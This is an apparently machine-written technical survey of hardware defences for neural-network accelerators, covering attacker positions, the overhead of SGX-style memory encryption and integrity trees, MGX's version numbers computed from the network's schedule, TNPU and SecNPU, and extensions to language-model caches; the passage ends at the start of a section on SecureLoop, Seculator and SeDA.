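# Hardware defences for neural networks designed around how the networks run

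## How accelerators run neural networks and what generic memory protection costs

A deep neural network (DNN) is a function built from many layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, combines it with stored numbers called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. Training a network means adjusting its weights until the outputs are good. Inference means running new inputs through the trained network without changing the weights. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in pixel values and the last layer produces one score per category. The arrays passed between layers are intermediate results, also called features or activations.

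An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built to run neural networks. It has many arithmetic units working in parallel and a small on-chip memory. Accelerators process medical data and camera images from cars, and they run models that cost a great deal to train, so attackers have reason to steal the weights, read a user's input or corrupt the output. Chip designers know how to defend ordinary processors and cryptographic chips against much of this. The same protection works on an accelerator but adds a lot of overhead, because it assumes that a program may access any memory location at any moment and that every bit matters equally. Neural networks don't need these assumptions, and a family of defences drops them to reduce the overhead. The possible saving depends on how an accelerator uses its memory, which parts of the system the attacker can reach, and how much overhead the generic protection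 adds.

### One layer through an accelerator

Most of the work in a DNN is multiplication and addition. In a dense layer, each output number is a weighted sum of all the inputs. In a convolutional layer, common in image processing, a small grid of weights slides across the input and produces a weighted sum at each position. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, write a convolutional layer as seven nested loops over the inputs in a batch, the output channels, the input channels, the two coordinates of the output and the two coordinates of the weight grid. All seven loop bounds depend on the shape of the layer, not on the values in the input. The layer then usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

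The arrays in these loops are called tensors, and they are often too big to fit in on-chip memory. A network with 100 million one-byte weights needs 100 MB, but the two accelerators that Xuan and colleagues simulate have much less. The one modelled on Google's first TPU has 24 MB of on-chip memory, and the one modelled on a Samsung phone processor has 480 KB. So the weights and intermediate results sit in off-chip memory, usually DRAM, and the accelerator brings them in one piece, called a tile, at a time.

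Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) describe the resulting cycle in *MgX*. The accelerator they use for testing is CHaiDNN, an open design from the chip maker Xilinx. It has two 512 KB buffers for inputs, two 288 KB buffers for outputs and two 128 KB buffers for weights.

For a layer whose input tensor fills 1 MiB, the control unit first requests a tile of the input and a tile of the weights from off-chip memory. While the arithmetic units work on these, the memory interface loads the next tiles into the other buffer of each pair. The arithmetic units multiply and add, the ReLU step sets negative sums to zero, and the accelerator writes the finished output tile back to off-chip memory. The next layer then reads the output as its input, possibly in tiles of a different shape.

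The accelerator repeats this layer after layer, following a schedule, an order that a compiler or designer fixed before the first input arrived. An ordinary processor has no such schedule. It runs any program it is given, and its caches keep whatever that program accessed recently.

### Three places to attack from

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by how much of the hardware the defender can still trust. It places the attacker outside the chip, at the chip, or in the supply chain.

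An attacker outside the chip can reach the off-chip memory and the wires that lead to it, and unencrypted data there are not hard to read. DRAM keeps its contents for a while after losing power, and for longer when it is cold. A cold-boot attack uses that delay to dump the memory. Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019), in *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks*, expected DNN accelerators to be vulnerable to this attack but had found no example. Five years later, Lee and colleagues reported one on a commercial accelerator for small devices. The attackers knew the format in which the model was stored, so they could locate the weights, correct the bit errors and rebuild a working network. Probing the wires is even simpler. Isakov and colleagues point out that the attacker only has to run one inference and record the model as it crosses the bus.

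An attacker in the same position can also corrupt data. Rowhammer flips bits in DRAM by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, and it needs no physical contact. In one demonstration that Lee and colleagues cite, flipping about 20 bits took no more than 100 seconds. An attacker with physical access to the device can instead use lasers or electromagnetic pulses, or drive false data onto the bus.

At the chip, an attacker can measure the computation or disturb it. A side channel leaks information through how a computation runs, such as its power use, electromagnetic radiation, timing or memory addresses. *Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (Xu, Arafin and Qu, 2021) tabulates what each channel had revealed by then. Caches and GPU performance counters had revealed only the network's architecture (the number, kind and size of its layers). Timing had revealed the architecture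 and inputs. Memory addresses, which an attacker outside the chip can also watch, had revealed the architecture and some of the weights. Power and radiation had revealed the architecture, inputs and weights, although researchers who recovered the weights assumed they knew the inputs, and vice versa.

In the later survey, Lee and colleagues are more cautious about power measurements. Attackers have used them to recover inputs, but mainly simple ones such as handwritten digits or a medical image on a plain background. An attempt to extract the weights from a commercial accelerator did not fully succeed even with very basic networks. Attackers have had more success recovering the architecture, including from larger commercial chips. Disrupting the chip is easier than extracting information from it. In one attack, clock glitches in 0.1% of the cycles significantly reduced accuracy, even though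 the attacker had no prior knowledge of the network. These attacks do not always require physical access. When several cloud customers share a reconfigurable chip, one customer's circuit can monitor or disrupt the power supply of another's. With much more effort, an attacker can open the package and probe the internal wires, or strip and photograph the chip layer by layer to recover its whole design.

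An attacker in the supply chain can plant a hardware trojan, a circuit added during design or manufacture without the original designer's knowledge. It usually stays inactive during ordinary factory tests because it needs a trigger, such as a rare data value or a sequence of unusual inputs. Once triggered, it can leak data, alter weights or outputs, or drain the battery. Because the trojan sits inside the part that other defences rely on, it could in principle steal or corrupt almost anything, and encrypting the memory does not stop it.

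Two things complicate this scheme. First, an accelerator usually receives its work from a host processor, and an attacker who controls the host's operating system may read the data before it reaches the accelerator. Second, some GPUs carry their memory in the same package as the processor, where the wires are hard to tap, and some threat models include that memory in the trusted hardware.

### What sets the workload apart

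Six properties of DNNs on accelerators matter for defence, and specialised schemes rely on one or several of them.

- The schedule is fixed. Which addresses the accelerator reads and writes, and in what order, follows from the network and not from the data, and the instructions contain no conditional branches. There are exceptions: some accelerators skip zeros or unimportant features at run time, and some networks stop early on easy inputs. Skipping is the milder case, because, as Hua and colleagues note, it leaves out accesses from the schedule but adds none.
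- Transfers are large. An accelerator fetches several kilobytes at a time, whereas a processor typically moves 64-byte cache lines.
- During inference the accelerator only reads the weights. It writes them once, when a model is loaded, and then not again until the owner changes the model.
- Random errors mostly do little harm, but chosen errors do a lot. Lee and colleagues cite an attack in which 10 to 20 well-chosen bit flips reduced a network with integer weights to random guessing. Floating-point weights have a weak spot even for accidents, since a flip in the top bit of the exponent changes a number enormously.
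- Many arithmetic units run in parallel, each on different numbers, so a power probe picks up a mixture.
- The secret is far larger than a cryptographic key. A key has 128 or 256 bits. The hypothetical 100 MB network above has 800 million, which is one reason why many attackers settle for the architecture, or for the category of the user's input, and leave the individual weights alone.

A fixed schedule also helps an attacker, because it gives memory traffic a regular pattern that encryption does not hide. One layer writes a region and the next layer reads it, so the first read after a series of writes marks a layer boundary, and the size of the region gives the size of the tensor. A region that the accelerator only ever reads must hold weights. Lee and colleagues report that researchers have reconstructed network architectures from this pattern alone. The general remedy, Oblivious RAM, makes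 the visible addresses independent of the real ones, but it uses a lot of bandwidth and adds a lot of delay. Isakov and colleagues warn that even then, the timing of accesses can reveal the structure.

Training tends to repair a flipped bit because it keeps updating the weights, but inference only reads them, so the error stays and keeps corrupting answers until somebody notices. A network's tolerance of random noise does not protect it against an attacker who can compute which bits would do the most damage, although that computation requires full knowledge of the network. Parallelism likewise protects best against an attacker who does not know the schedule, but the address pattern tends to reveal it. An attacker who learns the architecture from memory traffic also gains the missing input for a power attack on the weights.

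### Memory protection built for processors

Papers on accelerators take Intel's well-tested defence against attackers outside the chip as their generic baseline. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes the unit that protects the memory of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX is a trusted execution environment (TEE): hardware that isolates a computation from the other software on a machine and can prove to a remote user what it is running. The design treats everything outside the processor package, including the DRAM, as untrusted. *Memory encryption for general-purpose processors*, which covers the same engine, lists its aims as confidentiality, integrity and freshness, where freshness means that a read returns the latest value, not an earlier one.

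Confidentiality comes from counter-mode encryption. AES, the standard block cipher, turns 16 bytes into 16 other bytes under a secret key. The obvious way to use it would be to push the data straight through, but then equal data give equal ciphertext and patterns in the data remain visible. Counter mode uses AES to produce a pad instead:

$$\text{ciphertext} = \text{data} \oplus \text{AES}_K(\text{address} \,\|\, \text{version number})$$

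Here $K$ is a key that stays on the chip, $\|$ joins two numbers end to end, and $\oplus$ is XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. If a byte of data is 01101100 and the matching byte of the pad is 10110010, the memory holds 11011110. XORing the stored byte with the same pad byte gives back 01101100. A 64-byte block needs four 16-byte pads.

The version number counts the writes to a location and is needed because no pad may be used twice. Suppose the chip writes two different values to one address under the same pad, and an attacker records both ciphertexts. XORing the ciphertexts cancels the pad and leaves the XOR of the two values. ReLU layers produce many zeros, and wherever one value is zero, the attacker can read the other in plaintext. Including the version number and the address in the formula gives every write to every location a different pad. The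 count must never wrap around under the same key, so it has to be long, and SGX uses 56 bits.

Counter mode is also popular because it is fast. The pad does not depend on the data, so the engine can compute it while the data are still on their way from memory, leaving only the XOR to do when they arrive. This advantage shrinks if the engine has to fetch the version number from memory first.

Encryption alone does not stop tampering. In counter mode an attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips exactly that bit of the decrypted data, which is all that a bit-flip attack needs. So the chip stores an authentication tag with each block, a short keyed checksum:

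$$\text{tag} = H_{K'}(\text{ciphertext},\ \text{address} \,\|\, \text{version number})$$

$H$ is a hash function with a second secret key $K'$. The chip computes the tag at every write and recomputes it at every read, and a mismatch reveals that the data was changed. Because the tag depends on the address, the check also fails if someone moves a valid block with its tag to another address.

A replay attack gets past this check. The attacker saves a block together with its tag and version number, waits for the chip to overwrite them, and then puts all three back. They match one another, so the check passes. On an accelerator, this could restore weights that the model's owner had since corrected, or insert an earlier user's intermediate results into a later computation.

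The usual defence is an integrity tree. In the baseline used by Hua and colleagues, the chip packs eight 56-bit version numbers into one 64-byte memory line, along with a 56-bit tag that covers them. Each line has its own version number, which is used to compute the line's tag and is stored one level up, where eight version numbers again share a line. Each level is an eighth the size of the one below, until the top level is small enough to stay on the chip. If an attacker restores an old line of version numbers, its tag no longer matches the version number stored in the level above. Restoring that level as well only moves the mismatch up another level, and the attacker can't alter the top level because it is on the chip. The tree has to cover only the version numbers, not the data, because each data block's tag already ties the block to a version number.

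To read a single block, the chip must now fetch the data, the tag and the line that holds the version number. It checks that line against its parent in the tree and keeps climbing until it reaches a line that it has already verified and still holds in an on-chip cache. A write raises the version number, so the line that holds it must eventually be written back to memory too.

A processor generally cannot avoid this overhead by keeping the version numbers on the chip. A program may write one location a million times and its neighbour once, depending on its input and the branches it takes, so the processor cannot work out a block's write count when it next reads the block. It has to store the counts, and because there are too many to fit on the chip, they go in the same untrusted DRAM as the data. In an accelerator with a fixed schedule, the number of the current layer and a count of the inputs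 so far determine how often the accelerator has written any given tile, and both are small enough for on-chip registers. *MGX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022) computes version numbers in this way, and they need no tree because they never leave the chip. This method depends more on the program than on the chip, though. *SoftVN* (2022) lets software supply the version numbers on an ordinary processor, for applications that go through large data structures in simple patterns.

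### The price in traffic, time and circuit area

The 1 MiB tensor from above shows where the overhead comes from. It has 16,384 blocks of 64 bytes each. A 7-byte version number for each block takes 112 KiB, and an 8-byte tag for each takes 128 KiB. Together they take 240 KiB, about 23% of the tensor's size, not counting any tree. The 8-byte tag is an assumption, but a usual one. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same size when it puts the extra traffic from tags alone at 12.5%.

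The same arithmetic gives the size of the tree. The version numbers take 128 KiB instead of 112 KiB when packed eight to a line with a tag, and the levels above them take 16 KiB, 2 KiB and a few hundred bytes. This brings the total to about 274 KiB, or 27%, a share that hardly changes with the size of the memory.

Extra traffic should be close to the storage figure when an accelerator streams through a tensor, because one line of tags or version numbers then serves eight consecutive blocks. It should be somewhat higher for outputs, since the chip has to read the version numbers and also write them back.

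Hua and colleagues put the storage overhead of SGX's version numbers at 11%, or 7 bytes for every 64 bytes of data. In the introduction to their 2020 paper, they give the overhead of existing general-purpose schemes as 20–30%. In their own simulations, such protection slowed inference by 15% and training by 24%, and memory accesses rose by a larger percentage in both cases.

| Source | What the simulation covered | Extra memory traffic | Slowdown |
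|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, 2020 | Inference, four image classifiers | 29.0% | 15% |
| Hua and colleagues, 2020 | Training, approximated | 33.9% | 24% |
| Xuan and colleagues, 2026 | Inference, server accelerator | 30% | 22.04% |
| Xuan and colleagues, 2026 | Inference, edge accelerator | 28.29% | 21.10% |

For the 2020 figures, Hua and colleagues simulated the CHaiDNN circuit cycle by cycle and recorded its memory requests. They added the requests that SGX-style protection would cause, with 64-byte blocks, a tree with eight branches per node and a 4 KB cache for version numbers and tags, and ran them all through a simulator of two-channel DRAM. The training row deserves less weight than the inference row because CHaiDNN cannot train. They approximated the backward pass with inference operations and left out weight updates. The version published in 2022 gives an average overhead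 of 28% for DNN accelerators, over what they describe as a wide range of benchmarks.

The 2026 study by Xuan and colleagues uses different simulators and thirteen networks, including a speech recogniser, a recommendation model and a transformer. Its SGX-style baseline has larger caches (16 KB for version numbers, 8 KB for tags) and protects 16 GB of memory. The study also reports that memory accesses used 30.8% more energy on the server accelerator and 29.7% more on the edge one.

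Two groups with different chips, networks and caches thus found nearly the same extra traffic for inference, slightly more than calculated, so that part of the cost seems well established. The slowdown varies more. Hua and colleagues explain that some layers keep the arithmetic units so busy that a little more traffic delays nothing, and that writes can often proceed in the background. When the simulation had one memory channel instead of two, the slowdown grew significantly because more layers were waiting for memory. For a network that waits for memory nearly all the time, the percentage slowdown is probably close to the percentage increase in traffic.

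A bigger cache, the standard remedy in a processor, hardly helps. In the 2020 simulations, varying the cache size from 1 to 8 KB changed performance by less than 1.2%. The accelerator streams through its data and returns to a tensor only in a later layer, by which time a cache of that size holds other data. Bigger blocks help far more. With one version number and one tag per 512 bytes, the SGX-style scheme in the 2026 study slowed the server accelerator by 8.49% and the edge accelerator by 5.84%. So a good part of the slowdown from generic protection comes from using 64-byte blocks, which suit processors, and could be removed without a new way of handling version numbers. However, when large blocks do not line up with the tiles, the chip must fetch data it does not need in order to check a tag.

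None of these figures comes from a manufactured chip. The simulated server accelerator has 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth, a small fraction of what current data-centre accelerators have. Neither the 2020 nor the 2026 list of networks includes a large language model. The extra traffic per byte would carry over to a current accelerator running such a model, because it depends on the sizes of the block, the version number and the tag. It is less clear how far the slowdowns would carry over.

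Bandwidth also determines how much encryption hardware the chip needs. At 1 GHz and 20 GB/s, the server accelerator can take in 20 bytes per clock cycle. Xuan and colleagues list a fast, pipelined AES engine that delivers 16 bytes per cycle and occupies 78,800 gates, and a compact one that takes 11 cycles to deliver 16 bytes and occupies 9,200. To match the memory bandwidth, the chip would need two fast engines or fourteen compact ones, roughly 158,000 or 129,000 gates. For CHaiDNN, Hua and colleagues estimate that one engine for encryption and tags would add 16.3% to the accelerator's logic cells. That engine handles more than 8 gigabits (1 gigabyte) per second, well below what the two memory channels in their simulation can supply, so the real addition might be larger. A design that stores no version numbers still needs this encryption hardware, and each faster generation of memory requires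 more of it. Lee and colleagues list this overhead as an open problem in the field.

Intel found the overheads of the full scheme too high even for processors. *SecScale* (2024) reports that they limited the original SGX to between 128 and 256 MB of protected memory, little more than the hypothetical network above would need for its weights. Intel dropped that version from its 11th- and 12th-generation client processors. The server version that replaced it uses a different mode of encryption and has no integrity tree, which makes it faster and lets it protect more memory but leaves it without the tree's protection against replay. An accelerator that can compute its version numbers may be able to keep that protection without giving up size and speed.

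## MGX: version numbers computed from the network's schedule

An accelerator needs each version number twice, once when it encrypts a block on the way out to DRAM and again when it reads the block back. A processor stores the number between the two uses, whereas MGX computes it again. Hua and colleagues first published the scheme in a 2020 preprint, which spelt it MgX, and then in a 2022 conference paper with a broader evaluation. The two versions differ in their details and headline results, so this section identifies them by year.

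### Two functions and two requirements

In the 2020 version, a small unit on the chip supplies a version number with every memory request. It has two functions:

$$\text{VN} = \text{getVN}(S_{\text{MgX}},\ S_{\text{accel}},\ \text{ID})$$

$$\text{updateS}(S_{\text{MgX}},\ S_{\text{accel}})$$

ID identifies an object in memory, such as the weights or the output of one layer. $S_{\text{accel}}$ is information the accelerator already holds, mainly which layer it is working on. $S_{\text{MgX}}$ consists of two counters that MGX adds. The input counter goes up by one when a new input arrives, and the model counter goes up by one when the owner loads new weights. getVN computes a version number without changing the counters, and updateS advances them.

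getVN returns the model counter for weights, and the input counter followed by the layer's number for intermediate results. If the layer's number takes 8 bits of a 64-bit version number, a network with fewer than 256 layers can process $2^{56}$ inputs, which would take more than two million years at a thousand inputs per second, before the chip has to change its encryption key.

Hua and colleagues set two requirements for any such function:

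- Security: every write to a given address gets a different version number.
- Correctness: a read gets the number that the most recent write to that address used.

MGX doesn't need a completely fixed schedule. Reads can happen in any order and any number of times, because they don't change the write counts. Writes can also happen in any order, as long as no two writes to the same address use the same version number. Different addresses can share a version number because the address is also used to compute the pad.

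A layer whose input is too big for the on-chip memory writes its output several times. The accelerator computes a partial sum from the first input tile, writes it to DRAM, then reads it back and adds the next tile's contribution. With $t$ input tiles, the layer needs $t$ consecutive version numbers. If the previous number was $n$, the first round writes with $n+1$, the second reads with $n+1$ and writes with $n+2$, and the last writes the finished output with $n+t$. In the 2022 version of MGX, a program on a control processor inside the accelerator keeps the current number for each layer's output. For a 127-layer network, it stores 127 numbers plus one for the weights, using 1 KB of on-chip memory.

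### Three layers, two inputs and a training step

This example assumes a three-layer network and an accelerator that alternates between two regions of DRAM, A and B, for intermediate results. The owner has loaded one model, so the model counter is 1. In the table, 1.2 means input counter 1 followed by position 2. The network's input has position 1, the output of layer 1 has position 2, and so on, as in the pseudocode of the 2020 version.

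| Step | First input: reads | First input: writes | Second input: reads | Second input: writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store the input | none | A with 1.1 | none | A with 2.1 |
| Layer 1 | weights with 1, A with 1.1 | B with 1.2 | weights with 1, A with 2.1 | B with 2.2 |
| Layer 2 | weights with 1, B with 1.2 | A with 1.3 | weights with 1, B with 2.2 | A with 2.3 |
| Layer 3 | weights with 1, A with 1.3 | B with 1.4 | weights with 1, A with 2.3 | B with 2.4 |

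Region A receives 1.1, 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3, and region B receives 1.2, 1.4, 2.2 and 2.4. No number repeats, so the first requirement holds. Layer 2's read on the second input shows how the scheme meets the second requirement. By then the chip has written region B three times, and the right number is 2.2. The chip gets the first 2 from the input counter and the second from the position of layer 2's input, so it needs no record of what it did earlier. A shortcut connection, where a later layer also reads layer 1's output, works the same way as long as that output is still in memory.

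Training changes the weights and must also keep every intermediate result for later, so each result now gets its own region of memory. In the forward pass, the accelerator reads all the weights with version number 1, stores the input with 1.1 and writes the three outputs with 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first, computing gradients, which measure how much the error would change if a given number changed. A gradient takes the same version number as its intermediate result, which is safe because the two are stored at different addresses.

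Layer 3 reads the gradient of the network's output with version number 1.4, its stored input with 1.3 and its weights with 1. It writes a gradient for layer 2 with 1.3 and its new weights with 2. Layer 2 reads that gradient with 1.3, its stored input with 1.2 and its weights with 1, then writes a gradient for layer 1 with 1.2 and its new weights with 2. Layer 1 updates its weights in the same way. The next training step starts with both counters at 2.

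Halfway through the updates, layer 3's weights have version number 2, while the weights in layers 1 and 2 still have version number 1. The model counter therefore can't advance until the last update is finished, and writes before then have to use the counter plus one.

The 2022 version adds a separate count for gradients and starts each version number with two bits that mark the kind of data. The two bits close a small gap in the 2020 rules, which could repeat a version number in the same region. For example, with an 8-bit position, 1.1 is the number 257, so a region that held weights after their 257th update and later held the first input would get 257 twice.

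### Why the integrity tree becomes unnecessary

Generic protection uses a tree to stop an attacker from restoring old version numbers in DRAM. MGX keeps no version numbers in DRAM, so it doesn't need the tree. Suppose an attacker copies region A and its tags after layer 2 has processed the first input, then puts them back just before layer 3 reads region A for the second input. The old tag was computed with version number 1.3. The chip computes a tag with 2.3, finds that the two differ and rejects the data. The attacker can't supply the old version number to make the tags match because the chip doesn't read that number from memory.

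The formulas for the pad and the tag are the same as in generic protection, so the usual security argument still applies. The first requirement guarantees that the chip never uses a pad twice under one key, which counter mode needs to be secure. The tag is then as strong as the keyed hash function that produces it. Hua and colleagues point out that the version numbers can be public. Anyone who knows the network could work them out, but knowing them wouldn't help an attacker who can't change them.

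The program that computes the version numbers must be trustworthy, so the 2022 version of MGX runs it from on-chip memory and includes it in remote attestation, the procedure by which the accelerator proves to a distant user what it is running.

### The cost in simulation

For the 1 MiB tensor, SGX-style protection needs about 274 KiB of extra data. MGX with one 8-byte tag per 512 bytes needs 2,048 tags, or 16 KiB, which is about 1.6% of the tensor's size. MGX therefore saves about 258 KiB: 146 KiB by not storing the version numbers and their tree, and 112 KiB by using bigger authentication blocks.

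Hua and colleagues tested the two changes separately in 2022. With computed version numbers but a tag for every 64 bytes, inference was 8% slower than without protection, and training was 12% slower. With large authentication blocks but stored version numbers, the slowdowns were 16% and 20%. With both changes, they were 3.2% and 4.7%.

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | CHaiDNN, 1,024 multiplier blocks | Cloud: about 64,000 arithmetic units, 24 MB on chip; edge: about 1,000 units, 4.5 MB |
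| Memory bandwidth | Two DDR3 channels, about 21 GB/s | Cloud: four DDR4 channels, about 77 GB/s; edge: one, about 19 GB/s |
| Networks | LeNet, AlexNet, GoogleNet, ResNet-50 | AlexNet, VGG, GoogleNet, ResNet, BERT, DLRM (inference only) |
| Data per tag | 1 KB | 512 bytes, but 64 bytes for DLRM's tables |
| Extra traffic with MGX | Inference 0.8%, training 0.2% | Inference 2.4%, training 2.7% (cloud) and 3.5% (edge) |
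| Slowdown with MGX | Under 1% for both | Inference 3.2%, training 4.7% |
| Slowdown with SGX-style protection | Inference 15%, training 24% | 28% on average |

The often-repeated figure of under 1% comes from the 2020 version, which was tested on four image classifiers with 1 KB authentication blocks. The 2022 figures are a better guide because they cover more kinds of network, including BERT, a transformer (the type of network behind language models), and DLRM, a recommendation model. DLRM needs small authentication blocks because it looks up scattered rows in large tables.

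In 2020, MGX added almost no overhead even with one memory channel instead of two, so spare bandwidth alone doesn't explain the result. Without protection, AlexNet took 33.7 ms per run with one channel and 16.5 ms with two, so the single-channel accelerator must have spent much of its time waiting for memory.

The evidence for training is weaker. Both the 2020 and 2022 simulations left out the weight updates, so neither includes the writes that advance the model counter. The 0.2% traffic figure for training is also hard to reconcile with the design, since 8 bytes of tags per kilobyte would alone add 0.78%. Including the weight updates probably wouldn't change the overhead much, because they would need tags in the same proportion as other data.

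MGX also needs no on-chip cache for version numbers and tags, which saves circuit area.

### TNPU: a table of version numbers

*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also removes the tree from most of the memory, but it stores version numbers. It is designed for a neural processing unit (NPU), another name for an accelerator, that shares a chip and its DRAM with an ordinary processor, as in a phone. Software on the processor keeps a table with one version number for each tensor. The table sits in a 128 MB region of DRAM that a conventional integrity tree protects.

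Two instructions move data between the DRAM and the NPU's on-chip memory, and each carries a version number. When the NPU writes a tensor, the software increases the tensor's number in the table and puts the new number in the instruction. The hardware then includes it in the tag of every 64-byte block. When the NPU reads the tensor, the software looks up the number and the hardware checks the tags against it.

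If a layer works on its output one tile at a time, the software splits the tensor's entry into one entry per tile. In a matrix multiplication with four output tiles, the first tile may have reached version 2 while the others are still at 0. When all four have reached 2, the software merges their entries back into one. The table needed 1.3 KB on average and 7.5 KB for the most demanding workload.

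TNPU uses the version number only in the tag. It encrypts with AES-XTS, a mode that needs the key and the address but no counter. It also keeps one tag per 64 bytes, so the 12.5% overhead for tags remains.

In simulations with 14 workloads, Lee, Kim and colleagues found that tree-based protection slowed a small NPU by 21.1% and a large one by 17.3%. TNPU improved performance over tree-based protection by 10.0% and 7.5%, which left it roughly 9% to 10% slower than an unprotected NPU. With three NPUs sharing the memory, the improvements grew to 13.3% and 8.7%.

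In *Seculator*, which proposes a competing design, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2022) simulated TNPU on five image classifiers. TNPU was 22% slower than an unprotected accelerator, while a design similar to SGX was 32% slower. Both groups find that TNPU reduces the slowdown by about ten percentage points or a little less, but they disagree about how much remains.

If an accelerator's software can't supply version numbers, the hardware can track them instead. *Tunable Memory Protection for Secure Neural Processing Units* (2022) keeps counters and an integrity tree, but lets a counter cover memory areas of different sizes and treats read-only data separately. It reports a 13.5% improvement over conventional protection.

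### Language models

A language model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, then generates tokens (words or parts of words) one at a time until it produces a stop token, so the number of steps isn't known in advance. BERT, the transformer in the 2022 evaluation, takes in a whole text at once, so the evaluation doesn't cover this case.

Version numbers can be computed even when the number of steps isn't known in advance. Recurrent networks apply the same layers repeatedly, and Hua and colleagues treat each repetition as a further set of layers, so the chip only has to track the current repetition. For a language model, a counter of generated tokens serves the same purpose for ordinary intermediate results, but the attention cache needs more careful handling.

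For every token, each attention layer computes two vectors, called the key and the value (unrelated to encryption keys), and adds them as one entry to a cache in DRAM so that later tokens can use them. During one request, the accelerator writes each entry once and then reads it at every following step, so a single version number for the whole request meets both requirements. The token counter would be a poor choice because the chip would needlessly have to work out a different number for each earlier entry, using the entry's position to find the step that wrote it.

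This works only if authentication blocks line up with the entries. Suppose a vector takes 256 bytes and each tag covers 512 bytes. For the first token, the chip fills half a block with the vector and the other half with zeros, then encrypts the block. For the second token, it replaces the zeros with the new vector and encrypts the block again under the same version number. XORing a pad with zeros leaves the pad unchanged, so the second half of the first ciphertext is the pad itself. An attacker who saved that ciphertext can use it to decrypt the new vector. The attacker can also put the half-filled block back with its old tag, and the check will pass.

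The simplest remedy is to store one tag per 256 bytes, which raises tag overhead to 3.1%. The chip could instead hold unfinished blocks in on-chip memory until they are full, but with 32 layers and 8 pairs of vectors per layer, that takes 256 KiB for every request in progress.

Some systems use a small model to predict several tokens ahead and a large model to check them. If a predicted token is wrong, the accelerator overwrites that token's cache entries. The same address is then written twice within one request, so one version number per request is unsafe. The chip must also count attempts and record which attempt produced each block it kept.

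**Reused pages.** Servers commonly divide the cache into pages and give a page to a new request when the old one ends. If every request has its own number, the new contents get a new number and the first requirement holds. But a server works on many requests at once, so the chip can no longer use a single input counter to find the right number for a read. It needs a table of active requests, which takes 2 KB for 256 requests with 8-byte numbers.

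Requests that begin with the same instructions may share the cache pages that hold those instructions. Each version number must then belong to a page rather than a request, because one request may read a page that another wrote. A 40 GB cache divided into 2 MB pages needs 20,000 version numbers, which take up 160 KB. With 64 KB pages, the numbers take up 5 MB, which would be a lot to keep on the chip but would fit easily in a small tree-protected region like TNPU's. *SoftVN* has software keep a similar record on ordinary processors.

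The table that records where each page is stored must also be protected from tampering. An attacker who could change it could swap the entries for two pages from the same request and layer, which would exchange their positions in the text. The check would miss the swap because each page would still have a valid tag for its own address and both would have the same version number. Keeping the page table in trusted memory prevents this, as does making each page's position in the text part of its version number.

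In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network selects a few blocks of weights, called experts, for each token. This makes the addresses of the weights being read unpredictable, but one model counter still works for all the weights because inference never changes them. An observer may learn something from which experts the accelerator reads, which is a separate problem from encryption and tampering.

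Skipping intermediate results is also safe. Hua and colleagues emulated several ways of leaving out zeros and unimportant features when running ResNet-50. With one compressed format, the number of accesses per image varied between 1.94 and 2.24 million, and the same version numbers still worked. The accelerator must not read a result that it skipped, because that address still holds older data with an older version number. The compressed format avoids this by listing which results are present.

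A single version number for the whole model may not be enough when training a mixture-of-experts model. If the software updates only the experts used in a given step, one expert may have last changed at step 41 and another at step 57, so the chip needs a separate version number for each expert. For 60 layers with 256 experts each, these numbers take up 120 KiB.

So a language model loses the fixed schedule, but most of its version numbers can still be computed with the help of some tables. The location of those tables affects speed. In *SecNPU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied language models on an NPU that is a separate device from the processor. They found that when the processor manages version numbers and tags, the resulting communication takes about 40% of the time spent generating tokens. The share was similar across eleven models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters.

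Their own design moves this work to the NPU and generates text 1.51 times as fast as one where the processor does all of it. It uses cached counters that go up automatically with each write, so it appears to track version numbers without computing them from a schedule. The 40% figure may not apply to TNPU's original setting, where the processor and the NPU are on the same chip.

SecNPU, by Peng and colleagues, also handles data that moves. A compiler may rearrange the weights when it sends them to the NPU, which changes their addresses and invalidates their pads and tags. SecNPU keeps a table of the original addresses, in which each entry covers a block of up to 1 MB, so the NPU can check the data without the processor generating new tags. A server that moves cache pages would face the same problem.

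### If a version number repeats

A reset is the simplest way to repeat a version number. If the power fails and both counters return to zero but the encryption key stays the same, the chip reuses the same pads for new data. An attacker who kept the earlier ciphertext can then cancel the pad. Old blocks and their tags also become valid again.

MGX avoids this by setting new keys when it clears the accelerator's state at the start of each user session. The counters and keys must be reset together, and the new keys must never have been used before. If an attacker found a way to reset only the counters, the protection would fail.

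A scheduling error can have the same effect without a reset. Errors that break the correctness requirement are easy to notice because the chip computes the wrong number for a read, the tag doesn't match and the computation stops. But ordinary testing won't find errors that break the security requirement. If the accelerator writes two results to one address under the same number and reads each back with that number, every check passes and the network gives the right answers.

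The damage from a repeated version number depends on the type of encryption. For CHaiDNN, Hua and colleagues suggest AES-GCM, a standard combination of counter mode and authentication tags. A repeated number there can also let an attacker work out the secret used in the tags and forge new ones. A repeat does less harm in TNPU, which uses AES-XTS and so has no pad to repeat. It lets an attacker replay one old version of a block but doesn't reveal the contents. However, AES-XTS always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can see when a value hasn't changed.

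In generic protection, the hardware raises the version number at every write, so a faulty program can't cause a version number to repeat. MGX gives up that safeguard, so the compiler and the control program have to be correct. One way to check them is to record every write in a simulation and look for an address that received the same version number twice. Hua and colleagues did this for a genome-alignment accelerator, and for a video decoder they checked that it wrote each address in the output buffer only once per frame. A language-model server would need a much broader test, with requests that end early, share pages and discard tokens.

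## SecureLoop, Seculator and SeDA: matching integrity checks to tiles and layers

An accelerator that computes its version numbers, as MGX does, still has to store authentication tags in off-chip memory and read them back. It also needs enough encryption hardware to keep up with the memory. A cache helps less with tags than with version numbers. Shrivastava and Sarangi point out that in an SGX-style design, a 64-byte cache line of version counters covers 1,024 four-byte values, while a line of tags covers only 128.

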